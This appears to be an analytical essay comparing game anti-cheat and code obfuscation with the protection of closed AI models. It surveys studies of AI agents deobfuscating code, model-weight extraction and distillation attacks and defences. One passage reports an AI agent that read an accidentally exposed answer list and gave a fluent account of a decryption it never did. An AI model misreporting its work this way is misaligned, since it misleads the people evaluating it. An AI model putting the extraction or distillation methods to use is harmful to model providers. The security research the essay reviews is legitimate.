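| Game | Where its anti-cheat system runs | Strength rank | Average share of time cheats worked | Cheats followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Valorant* | Kernel, from start-up | 1 | 50% | 17 |
| *Fortnite* | Kernel | 2 | 70% | 29 |
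| *Overwatch 2* | Ordinary software | 6 | 74% | 10 |
| *Call of Duty: Warzone* | Kernel | 8 | 72% | 15 |
| *Counter-Strike 2* | Ordinary software | Joint 9 | 86% | 11 |
| *Battlefield 1* | Mostly on the server | 11 | 98% | 3 |

Kernel access didn't guarantee a strong result. *Warzone*'s system runs in the kernel but detected none of the team's kernel-based tests, and *Overwatch 2* ranked higher without kernel access. The tests couldn't measure defences on the server, such as analysis of how people play, so they probably underrate *Battlefield 1* and *Counter-Strike 2*. The status pages are also biased, because a seller who admits that a cheat is broken may lose a sale.

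*Valorant*'s 50% is an average across cheats, so even that game was not necessarily free of cheats half the time. For every game except *Rainbow Six Siege*, at least one cheat was listed as working every day the team followed it. A customer willing to switch sellers could probably have cheated throughout.

Across the 11 games, the strength of the defences correlated most closely with the average price of a cheat, at 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Cheats also tended to work less of the time in games with stronger defences (a correlation of −0.765). The number of people playing a game had almost no relationship with price (−0.101), so sellers weren't simply charging more for popular games.

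Eleven games are a small sample. A standard calculation that treats them as independent gives a 95% range of about 0.81 to 0.99 for the first correlation and −0.94 to −0.31 for the second. The games aren't fully independent, since three use Easy Anti-Cheat and two use Valve's system. Collins and colleagues also averaged the prices for each game because differences between sellers obscured the pattern. One site charged an average of $14 a month and another $128. The 0.948 therefore describes average prices, and the price of a single cheat is a much weaker guide to the defences it has to overcome. Still, the correlation with price is strong even at the bottom of its range. The explanation is that a better defence takes more work to defeat, and customers pay for that work.

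To estimate revenue, the team collected traffic figures for 80 sites in Europe and North America and used the formula

monthly revenue = average monthly price × visits × share of visits that lead to a purchase.

The researchers took the share of visits that end in a purchase from general online retail, where it ranges from 0.7% to 4%. EngineOwning, the busiest site, had 509,720 visits a month and an average price of $13.80, which gives an estimated revenue of $49,000 to $281,000 a month. For all 80 sites, the estimate is $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, from 30,000 to 174,000 buyers a month. The top of each range is almost six times the bottom, entirely because of the range in the assumed purchase rate. In their 2025 talk, the researchers gave only the higher number of buyers.

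Two checks suggest that the true figures are nearer the top of the estimated range, or above it. Payment records from a lawsuit showed that Veteran Cheats had sold 5,848 cheats for *Destiny 2* in 19 months, while the formula gave at most 3,699. Another site, Cheat Army, had 1,188 active customers in its online chat group, while the formula gave between 218 and 1,244 customers based on the site's 31,100 monthly visits.

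Intorqa, a game-security company, gives a much larger estimate. SecurityBrief UK's *Video game cheat economy grows into USD $8.5bn giant* (2026) reports that Intorqa values cheat subscriptions at $3.5 billion and related services, such as disguising a banned computer, at another $5 billion. The subscriptions alone come to 48 times the top of the university estimate. The gap is partly because the university team left out Chinese and Korean sites, sales through forums and free cheats. But Intorqa makes its money fighting cheats, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

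Lawsuits have done little to shrink this market. Most countries don't ban the sale of cheats, although South Korea and China do. Blizzard, the publisher of *Overwatch 2*, won $8 million from the seller Bossland, which then closed. Bungie, which makes *Destiny 2*, won several cases, and most of the sites it sued stopped selling cheats for that game. But all of them were still selling cheats for other companies' games when the team wrote.

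Game companies prefer to publish how many cheaters they have stopped. EA reported more than 330,000 for the open beta of *Battlefield 6*, a public trial in August 2025. GamesRadar+'s *As Battlefield 6 cheats already infest the open beta* describes these as blocked players, but such a count can include several attempts by the same person. The article also reports that cheats appeared right after the first day and that some paid ones got past the system. We can't tell whether a rise in a company's total of blocked cheaters comes from better defences or more cheating unless we also know how many it missed.

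### What a model behind an API has in common with them

The Xbox One's chip added physical protection to obfuscation, but attackers owned the console and could restart it as often as they liked while they worked on breaking it. A closed AI model doesn't need this physical protection against its customers, because they never hold the hardware. But some of the console's methods are still useful in data centres. Harrison and colleagues note that server processors now encrypt each customer's memory with a separate key, as the Xbox One does for its compartments. This could make it harder for an intruder on a shared machine to read a model's weights.

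Closed models resemble online games most closely in keeping secrets on the server, and a model's developer can keep more of them there. A shooter has to send some secrets, such as opponents' positions, to the player's machine. An API only has to send answers, never the weights, though a customer can use those answers for distillation. In both cases, the server can't protect information that the user needs to use the product.

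The developer of a closed model can also repair it continually, and more easily than a game company can repair a game, because customers don't have to install updates and attackers have no old version to work on. This helps most with safeguards, because someone who has found a way around them depends on the live service, as a game cheat does, and may have to start again after each repair.

Repair does much less against copying. A cheat for last month's version of a game may be useless today, but a student model trained on another model's answers from last month keeps working whatever the developer changes afterwards. The developer has to notice the copying while it is happening to stop it. That means identifying offenders by their behaviour, as a game company does when it checks for cheating only on its server, and risking bans on honest customers.

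## Experiments with people and AI agents reading obfuscated code

How soon a protection is cracked depends not only on its strength but also on who attacks it and how hard they try. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of obfuscation by giving similar people the same program with and without it. The few such experiments used small programs and students, and found that obfuscation slows most people but may hardly delay the fastest. More recently, researchers have tested AI agents, which are language models that run commands and analysis tools without a person directing each step. Agents needed few resources to defeat several single methods of obfuscation, but failed more often when methods were layered. They often extracted a program's secret without removing the obfuscation.

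### How far obfuscation slows programmers

*A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) reports five experiments with 74 students at four universities. The students worked on decompiled code from two Java programs, a racing game and a chat client, each just over 1,000 lines long. For each program, they answered two questions about the code and made two changes to it. In the game, for example, they had to find the lines that count laps and change the code so that the car never ran out of fuel. Each student spent up to two hours on each program and received a different version of the code each time.

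Two of the experiments compared clear code with code in which random names had replaced the originals:

| | Master's students, clear | Master's students, renamed | PhD students, clear | PhD students, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct changes | 15 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 33 of 38 | 24 of 40 |
| Average time per correct change | 11.4 min | 14.8 min | 4.5 min | 9.9 min |
| Correct answers | 11 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 23 of 38 | 27 of 44 |
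| Average time per correct answer | 7.4 min | 19.0 min | 4.8 min | 12.5 min |

Across both groups, students got 86% of changes right with clear code and 53% with renamed code. The paper reports odds ratios of 0.14 for the master's students and 0.23 for the PhD students, which make the drop look larger than the success rates do. The master's students' odds of success fell by a factor of about seven, while their success rate fell by about half, from 83% to 40%. Renaming didn't significantly reduce the number of questions students answered correctly, but correct answers took about 2.6 times as long in both groups. For the PhD students, the effect size (Cliff's *d*) was 0.65, which means that a randomly chosen time with renamed code would be longer than one with clear code in about 83% of cases, ignoring ties.

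Opaque predicates, the always-true or always-false tests that hide junk code, were less effective than renaming. They tripled the length of the programs, yet the 16 master's students in that experiment got 22 of 28 changes right with them and 21 of 32 without. Correct changes took 8.6 minutes instead of 5.6. It is surprising that renaming worked better, because it leaves a program's logic in plain view. A likely reason is that the students could run the code in a debugger, where junk branches never execute, but a debugger can't restore lost names. The comparison also favoured renaming because the researchers used opaque predicates that decompilers could handle. They wrote this version themselves, since the available tools produced code that made decompilers fail.

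When a single crack is enough to defeat a product's protection, the fastest attacker matters more than the average one. The fastest PhD student on each task with renamed code finished within 10 minutes. On three of the eight tasks, that student was faster than everyone who had clear code. Obfuscation that more than doubles the average time may therefore do little to make a protection last longer if enough people attack it.

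Another student experiment tested VarMerge, which disguises a program's data by combining variables. *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella, 2016) reports that VarMerge cut the number of successful attacks per unit of time to a sixth. Renaming had cut the same kind of measure to between a third and a quarter for changes to the Java programs. The experiments used different programs and languages, so the figures don't establish that VarMerge is the stronger method. We also can't scale up either figure to estimate the delay for a commercial game, which is thousands of times larger and has experienced attackers.

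### How professionals attack protected programs

Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues studied more experienced attackers in *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017). Three security companies had hired professional penetration testers, who attack products with the owner's permission, to test programs that each had several protections. The programs ranged in size from a media player with about 6,500 lines of code to a one-time-password system with more than 330,000. The testers tried to defeat the player's copy protection, forge a licence key and log in without valid credentials.

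Seven researchers attached 459 notes to the testers' three reports and used the notes to model how the attackers worked. The researchers couldn't measure the delay because the reports didn't include how much time each activity took, and three reports are too few to show what is typical.

The testers considered undoing a protection difficult and laborious, so they preferred to leave it in place and change what the program did while it ran. They also kept estimating how much work each approach would need, and dropped those that seemed to need too much. Ceccato and colleagues conclude that the effort an attacker expects can matter more than a protection's real strength, so even a weak method is worth adding if it looks like more work. The later hypervisor bypasses of Denuvo show the same preference for leaving a protection in place and changing what happens while the program runs.

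In a follow-up study, *Understanding the behaviour of hackers while performing attack tasks*, Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues added a public challenge that anyone could enter. They report that the professionals tried to develop repeatable, automated attacks, while the challenge's participants made many different attempts by hand to save effort. An automated attack takes longer to prepare, but it is more dangerous to a vendor because the attacker may be able to reuse it on the next release.

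### People working with AI assistants

AI assistance might let people with less skill attempt this work. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people, 24 who classified themselves as novices and 24 as experts. Each participant analysed two compiled programs of fewer than 500 lines, one with an AI assistant built into the decompiler and one without. The assistant could summarise a function, suggest names and answer questions. Participants then explained in writing how each program worked. Two researchers scored the explanations from 0 to 8, and the team calculated a rate of understanding by dividing each score by the time taken.

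The novices gained most, with their rate rising by about 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute in the paper's rounded figures. The experts' rate did not change significantly. The paper describes the assisted novices as reaching expert level because their rate didn't differ significantly from the experts', but a test on groups of 24 can miss a considerable difference.

The size of the novices' gain is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives their unassisted rate as 0.06, which would make the improvement only about 17%. The paper's other, lower figure is more plausible, since unassisted novices scored 3.12 on average and novices typically spent about 70 minutes on a program.

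Experts did save time on standard algorithms, which they recognised up to 2.4 times as fast with the assistant, but they lost time on two functions that the researchers had designed for the test. For someone trying to steal a product's secrets, the time saved is worth less than the time lost, because the valuable code is usually the part that isn't standard. The assistant also suggested security flaws that didn't exist, and three participants included one in their explanations. The paper found errors in 20 of 96 explanations, and participants had written half of those without AI. EURECOM, one of the institutions involved, therefore overstates the problem when it says in its summary that AI suggestions misled participants in about 20% of sessions.

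Basque and colleagues used GPT-4o and other models from 2024, which are far behind current ones. Participants could read the programs but not run them, and the programs contained no deliberate obfuscation, so the study is evidence about how well compiling alone hides a program's logic. If AI also helps novices with obfuscated code, it could greatly shorten how long protections last, because at times only one or two people have been cracking Denuvo. But cracking a modern game is far harder than understanding a 500-line program faster.

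### Language models given protected code

Renaming hindered students more than opaque predicates did, but it barely affects strong language models on short programs. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate functions from four languages into Python. They used 164 short problems and applied five protections to the source code, including two kinds of renaming and inserting junk branches. A translation counted as correct only if it passed the problem's tests.

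| Model | Clear code | Protected code | Protected code, after the model had tried to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% | 41.0% |

These are all older models, and the two strongest lost almost nothing. Asking a model to clean up the code first usually made the results worse, because it introduced errors into functions it could already translate. The test was easy, though. The problems come from HumanEval, a public benchmark from 2021 that was probably in the models' training data, so a model might recognise an exercise despite the new names, which it couldn't do with a company's private algorithm.

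Compiled programs are harder. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models received decompiled code from obfuscated programs and tried to rewrite it clearly. The models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are again older ones. When the researchers combined all six obfuscation methods, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.89% for preserving the program's meaning, ahead of two smaller models that specialise in binary code or deobfuscation.

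That score measures how closely the rewritten code resembles the original, so it doesn't mean that the model recovered 63% of the functions. When the only protection was the insertion of false branches, the obfuscated code scored 71.04% before any model rewrote it, and DeepSeek-R1's version scored 69.38%. That version was almost two thirds easier to read by a standard estimate of reading effort, but it was no closer to the original in meaning by the similarity score. An analyst who trusted the tidier code could be worse off, as Kohli and colleagues warned about AI-assisted decompilers.

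### AI agents working alone

Besides rewriting text, an agent can run analysis tools, test a theory about the program and try again. In December 2025, *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, by Nishizaka and colleagues, tested three agents on 24 puzzles from that year's security competitions. In each puzzle, the agent had up to three attempts to find a secret text or an input that the program would accept.

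The protections included concealment, such as code that stays encrypted until it runs, and complication, such as a private virtual machine. Sorting the published results by protection shows where the agents struggled:

| Agent | Solved, of 24 | Puzzles with both concealment and complication, of 5 | All other puzzles, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.5) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Codex CLI (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | 14 | 0 | 14 |
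| ChatGPT-5.2 Pro | 19 | 2 | 17 |

The five puzzles that combined concealment and complication were also hard for people. Where the organisers published figures, at most 5.2% of competing teams had solved them. The agents may have failed because of the combination, or the designers may have put their strongest protections on the puzzles that were already hardest.

Private virtual machines alone gave limited protection. Agents solved six of the eight puzzles that used one by writing their own tools to interpret the invented instructions. Taking away the decompiler also made almost no difference. Claude Code solved 17 puzzles without it and 15 with it. Protections meant to confuse decompilers may therefore do little against an agent that can read machine instructions directly.

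Agents and people didn't always find the same things difficult. Only 2.1% of teams solved a puzzle based on connecting pipes, but every agent solved it, in 7 to 32 minutes. Nishizaka and colleagues think the agents recognised a familiar type of logic puzzle beneath the code. For another puzzle, the designers altered open-source software so that its instruction codes no longer had their standard meanings. Human solvers used the published source code to see what had changed, but the agents kept assuming the standard meanings and failed. Agents also spent time on decoy functions that never run, and stuck to plans that weren't working.

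Including runs without a decompiler, 21 of the 24 puzzles (88%) were solved by at least one agent. This combined score matters more to a vendor than any single agent's score, because an attacker can try every agent. But the puzzles were small programs with definite answers, and a commercial product may have no such answer to confirm that an attack has succeeded.

Elastic, a company whose security products have to deal with obfuscated malware, varied the protection on a single program. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) reports on an April test in which Claude Opus 4.6 looked for an eight-character password in a small program. The researchers protected copies of it with Tigress, an academic obfuscator, and let the model read the code but not run it. Two of the 22 tests failed for technical reasons. The others gave these results:

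| Protection | Programs tested | Solved | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | $0.43 |
| One method | 6 | 4 | $0.47 to $6.00 |
| Two methods | 6 | 3 | $1.08 to $3.85 |
| Heavier combinations | 7 | 0 | – |

Making the obfuscation settings more aggressive hindered the model less than adding layers did. Elastic took six of the protected programs that the model had solved and applied the same methods at their most aggressive settings, and the model solved all six again. One cost 4.5 times as much to solve as before, but another cost slightly less, so the cost of a single run is only a rough guide to difficulty.

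The failures don't show what the model could have done with more time, because a second copy of the model supervised each attempt and stopped it if it seemed stuck, usually after it had cost a few dollars. Elastic thought the model might have solved some of the harder programs with a larger budget and a little guidance. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

A few dollars per program matters more to some attackers than to others. A company that analyses 10,000 malware samples would pay $4,300 at $0.43 each, the cost for the unprotected program, and $60,000 at $6 each. Someone who wants one valuable secret could spend a thousand times Elastic's limit of $10 per program and still pay only $10,000. By Volckmann's estimates, a crack in the first week could cost the publisher of a $50 million game about $10 million, a thousand times as much.

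In a one-week project, Elastic also used Opus 4.6 to write three obfuscation schemes aimed at the model itself, and the final version of each defeated it. One wrapped the program in 100,000 layers of encryption. A computer could run the result in about 55 milliseconds, but the model, which wasn't allowed to run it, spent 56 minutes and nearly $10 without reaching the program inside. Elastic expects this advantage to shrink as agents get better tools for running programs. The researchers could read the model's reasoning after each attempt and adjust the scheme, so the results may not carry over to a different model. They doubted that another scheme, which relied on a decoy, would delay a skilled person for five minutes.

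### Getting the secret without removing the obfuscation

Quarkslab, a French company that sells software protection, tested AI agents that could run code. It started the tests after a customer said AI had made obfuscation useless, and described them in August 2026. The agents mostly used Claude Opus 4.6, with Opus 5 in later sessions, and had to recover text hidden in small protected programs. Recovery took about 45 minutes on average. Quarkslab doesn't report a success rate or an average time for unprotected programs.

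Quarkslab never saw an agent undo the obfuscation. When the code was too dense to read, the agents ran selected parts of it and collected the result. Quarkslab counts this in obfuscation's favour, since the agents had to abandon the easiest route. But the professionals in the 2017 study also avoided undoing protections, and a vendor hiding a decryption key loses it whether the attacker undoes the obfuscation or bypasses it. Bypassing is less useful to someone who wants to understand an algorithm and build it into another product, so obfuscation may protect algorithms better than it protects keys.

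Some reports described work that the agents hadn't done. In one session, the researchers had accidentally left the list of hidden texts where the agent could read it. The agent returned the right texts with a fluent account of a decryption it had never carried out. In other sessions, it delivered a program that supposedly decoded the secret but only printed it. The agent had found some of these secrets through real analysis and taken others from an earlier session with the same secret.

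An evaluator who checks only the final answer would count a copied answer as a broken protection and so overstate the success rate. Nishizaka and colleagues reduced this risk by reading the agents' logs and excluding runs in which an agent had used published solutions.

Quarkslab concludes that obfuscation is still useful because it multiplies an attacker's costs, even though AI lets an attacker run many attempts in parallel overnight. The company earns money from protection, so it benefits from this conclusion, and its own results don't show how large the increase is because they don't include times for unprotected programs. Elastic, which would gain if obfuscation stopped protecting malware, did measure the increase for one small program. When the model succeeded, the cost rose from $0.43 without obfuscation to as much as $6.60 with it. Obfuscation clearly still adds to the cost of an attack,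 but that cost can remain very low.

### Rebuilding games and cloning programs

By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take volunteer teams years. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), 404 Media reported that decomp.dev, a site for these hobbyists, had announced on 15 October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

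TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because software can automatically check the result against the original. In the strictest form of this work, the agent writes source code for one function, compiles it with the compiler the game's developers used, and compares the output with the same function in the game. If the machine instructions differ, the agent can see where, change the code and try again. If they match, the new source is a correct reconstruction of that function. Invented answers like those in Quarkslab's tests would fail the comparison.

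A reliable check also makes an unreliable agent useful. Suppose an agent writes a matching function on one attempt in five, and its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one match in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Without the check, somebody would have to read all 20 versions to find a correct one. Several agents can also work on different functions at once, so a project that used to rely on a few volunteers working in the evenings is now limited mainly by how much computing its organisers can afford.

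This is stronger evidence about compiled code than about obfuscation. Many of the games that hobbyists rebuild are older console titles without deliberate obfuscation, so the agents have to reverse only the compiler's work. If a game were obfuscated, an agent couldn't check its work by matching instructions, because even a perfect copy of the developer's source code wouldn't compile to the same ones. The agent would have to compare what the two programs do instead, which can be automated but can miss differences on inputs that nobody tries.

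Someone who only wants a program that does the same job as another can copy the original's behaviour without reading its code. 404 Media also reported mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products, whose status under copyright law is unclear. An agent can open the same document in the original and the clone, compare the results and correct the clone until they match. Obfuscating the original's code wouldn't prevent this, and neither would running the original on a server, as long as customers can see its output. A copier can likewise check a copy against a closed AI model's answers.

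## Experiments in copying a model through its interface

By 2016, researchers were copying machine-learning models from the models' answers. The first attacks recovered a model's exact weights, but only for very simple models. For large language models, published attacks have recovered no more than a single layer of weights. Training a substitute on a model's answers works much better, and most defences researchers have tested fail once the copier adapts to them.

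### Numbers or behaviour

*JudgeStealer* (2026) calls recovering a model's internal numbers "component extraction" and copying only its abilities "functionality extraction." Parameter error, the typical gap between a recovered weight and the true one, is the natural measure of success for component extraction. Functionality extraction produces a substitute with different weights, so researchers measure the substitute's score on a task or how often it agrees with the original.

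A copy's score and its agreement with the original can differ considerably. If two models each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, they agree on all 100 if they miss the same ten, but on only 80 if none of their mistakes overlap. A rival with a product to sell cares mostly about the score, while someone who wants to find the original's weaknesses by studying the copy cares more about agreement.

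### From simple classifiers to BERT

Copying a model with 100 inputs takes about 101 queries using the algebra that Tramèr and colleagues published in 2016. At a tenth of a cent per query, roughly what such services charged a few years later, that costs about ten cents. Other researchers then recovered small neural networks almost exactly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why those methods don't work on language models. Among other problems, the methods require tiny changes to the input, which are impossible with whole words, and they can't handle several of a language model's standard components.

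Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried to build a substitute instead. They built services on BERT, a language model Google had released publicly, and trained copies on the services' answers. They made the questions from Wikipedia text, with some words shuffled or replaced. Most of the costs are estimates based on Google's price list.

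| Task | Queries | Cost | Original's score | Copy's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a sentence is positive | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Answer yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| The same, with 50 times as many queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

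The $5 copy is worse than its score suggests, because always giving the more common answer scores 62.1% on that task. The copy closed only a third of the gap between that baseline and the original model's score, while the $516 copy closed about three quarters of it.

Even random strings of words worked as queries for most of the tasks, and a copy trained on them judged sentiment with 90.1% accuracy. Hiding the service's confidence scores gave little protection, lowering the copy's score by 0.1 points on the first task and 0.7 on the second.

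These prices don't include the most expensive part of the model, because both the services and the copies started from BERT. The copier got BERT's general knowledge of language for free and paid only to reproduce the last stage of training. The copies also matched the services much less closely on strange inputs. On a fourth task, finding answers in a passage, agreement scored with partial credit was 86.6 on ordinary questions but 59.2 or lower on nonsensical ones.

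### One layer of a production model

Carlini and colleagues were the first to recover exact weights from a commercial language model. A language model's last layer turns a fairly short internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because all the scores come from this short list, an attacker who collects enough of them can work out the list's length (the model's "width") and the layer's weights, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

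The team had OpenAI's permission to test five models. Extracting the whole layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, two older models. The typical error in the extracted weights was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, whereas random weights were off by about 0.02 in the team's tests on open models. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team recovered only the width, which cost $200 for one and $800 for the other. It estimated that extracting the layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but didn't do so, to keep the weights secure.

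The layer is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model on which the team also tested the method, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million out of 65 billion (0.4%). Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer, although the width gives some indication of a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

The attack exploited two API features that let customers see the probabilities of likely next tokens and adjust tokens' scores. The attack costs about ten times less with both features than with one, so a provider can make it much more expensive by refusing requests that combine them. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the team warned them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have since restricted access to the probabilities.

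Carlini and colleagues knew of no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer. In August 2026, *JudgeStealer* still cited their result as its example of recovered weights. The other component attack it describes identifies only a model's family.

### The 2023 imitation study

By 2023 many people believed that cheap copies had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. They didn't have to query OpenAI for their main dataset, because users had already posted tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations online.

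About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of knowledge, factual recall and programming, the copies did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more imitation data didn't improve their results on these tests.

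The copies had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the raters missed the factual errors. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, one copy followed ChatGPT's layout closely but got the content completely wrong. The researchers had also left programming questions out of the human ratings because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, which probably made style count for even more.

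Imitating a narrow skill worked much better. With about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs on the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, a copy's accuracy on such questions approached ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation can transfer a specific skill, but that a broad copy would need far more data or a stronger base model. Their imitation data was about a thousandth the size of a base model's training data, too little to supply the knowledge the base model lacked.

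### What reasoning traces changed

The 2023 copies learned from finished answers. Newer models first write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text in which they work through a problem, and a model trained on that trace can learn the method. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and several smaller models it had trained on R1's output. One of these has 1.5 billion weights, as few as the smallest model in the 2023 study. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that it solved 81.4% of 500 competition mathematics problems, against R1's 91.6%. Imitating R1's style wouldn't be enough to reach that score, because the problems have definite answers. But the small model scored only 32.6% on a science and mathematics exam where R1 scored 87.1%.

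Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the traces themselves contribute. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on R1's responses to 10,000 questions:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Science and mathematics exam | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| R1's answers only | 61.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| R1's answers and full traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

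Training on the answers alone made the student worse at everything tested, while training on the traces raised its exam score by half. The traces barely improved its competition mathematics, possibly because the student's developers had already tuned it for that test. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 42.1% to 59.6% in competition mathematics but got worse at programming.

A copier can also keep training the student after distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced better mathematical reasoning than either method alone. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions the model sometimes finds. If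 a student solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average, it has a 0.6% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 100, that chance rises to 47%. A copy that still makes many mistakes after distillation can therefore be a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

These results are consistent with the 2023 study, which had found that imitation works on narrow tasks and that a stronger base model helps. By 2025 the free base models were much stronger, and mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can check the answers.

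### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested removing the reasoning completely, along with eight other changes to a model's output. The simulated copier used every answer unfiltered. Removing the reasoning lowered the student model's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but didn't affect its programming score. The other changes made little difference. Heavy paraphrasing left the mathematics score at 69.4%. Corrupting 30% of the answers lowered the conversation score from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 and hardly affected mathematics or programming, though honest customers would have received the corrupted answers too.

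Even the drop to 31.4% may exaggerate the protection. Jiang's student was the same Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues measured at 71.2% on the same mathematics test before any training. The two teams may have run the test differently, but if their scores are comparable, even the undefended copy learned no mathematics from its teacher. In that case, removing the reasoning mainly made the student worse than it was before training, which the copier could have avoided by not training it.

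Zhang and colleagues tried to get around hidden reasoning. They bought 10,000 answers with summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, for $173, and trained a separate model to write plausible reasoning that fitted them. A Qwen model trained on this invented reasoning scored 76.0% in competition mathematics and 43.7% on the exam. The same model scored 68.4% and 27.6% when trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone.

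Much of this gain came from R1, however. The model that wrote the reasoning had learned to do so from R1's traces, and training the student directly on those traces gave 72.2% and 43.7%. The commercial model therefore added about four points in mathematics and nothing on the exam. When the team used a much weaker open model in place of R1, the student finished only two or three points above its untrained level. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to help most when the target is far stronger than any model the copier already has, which is also when copying would hurt the provider most.

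In September 2026 Javaheri and colleagues reported a similar attack on summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. In a trial with an open teacher model, student models trained on reconstructed reasoning at first did worse than those trained on the full traces, but reinforcement learning almost eliminated the gap. The results for Claude and GPT were similar. The team had full traces from those two models for comparison because of a separate security flaw, which Google had already fixed in Gemini. The students were small, the tests covered only mathematics, and the team avoided the companies' strongest models. The team told all three companies, which approved publication.

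A provider could make summaries less informative, but this would also hurt honest users. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as someone who wants to train a copy of the model on it. Javaheri and colleagues think less informative summaries make sense only in particular subjects, such as cybersecurity, where a provider may have good reason to refuse requests anyway.

### Answers that make poor training data

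A provider can instead try to keep its answers useful to readers while making them bad for students. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how a model chooses each token. The defender uses a small stand-in for the copier's student, and gives every possible next token the score

log *p*(token) / τ + λ × *h*(token).

Here *p* is the probability the model would normally give the token, τ controls how random its choices are, and *h* estimates how much training on the token would harm the stand-in. The model is more likely to choose tokens with higher scores. Raising λ makes the text worse for training students, but also makes the model itself less accurate.

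In the original test, a teacher using the defence still solved 70% of school mathematics problems, and training on its traces left the student worse than before. Making the text more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. But even 70% is a large drop. In later tests the same teacher solved 87% without the defence, so the defence had more than doubled its error rate.

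Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) ran those later tests in *The Distillation Game*, using a milder setting and two kinds of copier. A passive copier trained on every trace equally, while an adaptive one gave more weight to traces that seemed useful. The researchers also tested a defence of their own that needs less computation and blends the teacher's choices with those of a small model.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive copier's student | Adaptive copier's student | Time to generate text |
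|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Blending with a small model | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's accuracy by 23 points when the copier was passive, but by only about five when the copier adapted. The defense also lowered the accuracy of the provider's own model by roughly five points and made text take almost three times as long to generate. The adaptive copier only reweighted the traces it already had, so a more resourceful one could do better.

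Libon and colleagues found that even simpler countermeasures worked. The defence often makes a model repeat itself, and deleting the repetitions was enough to raise students above their untrained level at every setting where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. At the three mildest settings, doubling the number of queries almost cancelled the defence. A strict limit on queries would also hurt honest customers, who will ask again when they get a wrong answer.

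Some APIs let customers write the first words of the model's reply, which weakened the defence further. Anthropic removed this feature from Claude starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Reinforcement learning also undid the protection in Javaheri and colleagues' tests. When the defence cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30%, the student almost caught up with one trained on clean traces. The damage to the student lasted only when the defence cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, which made the teacher too inaccurate to be worth copying.

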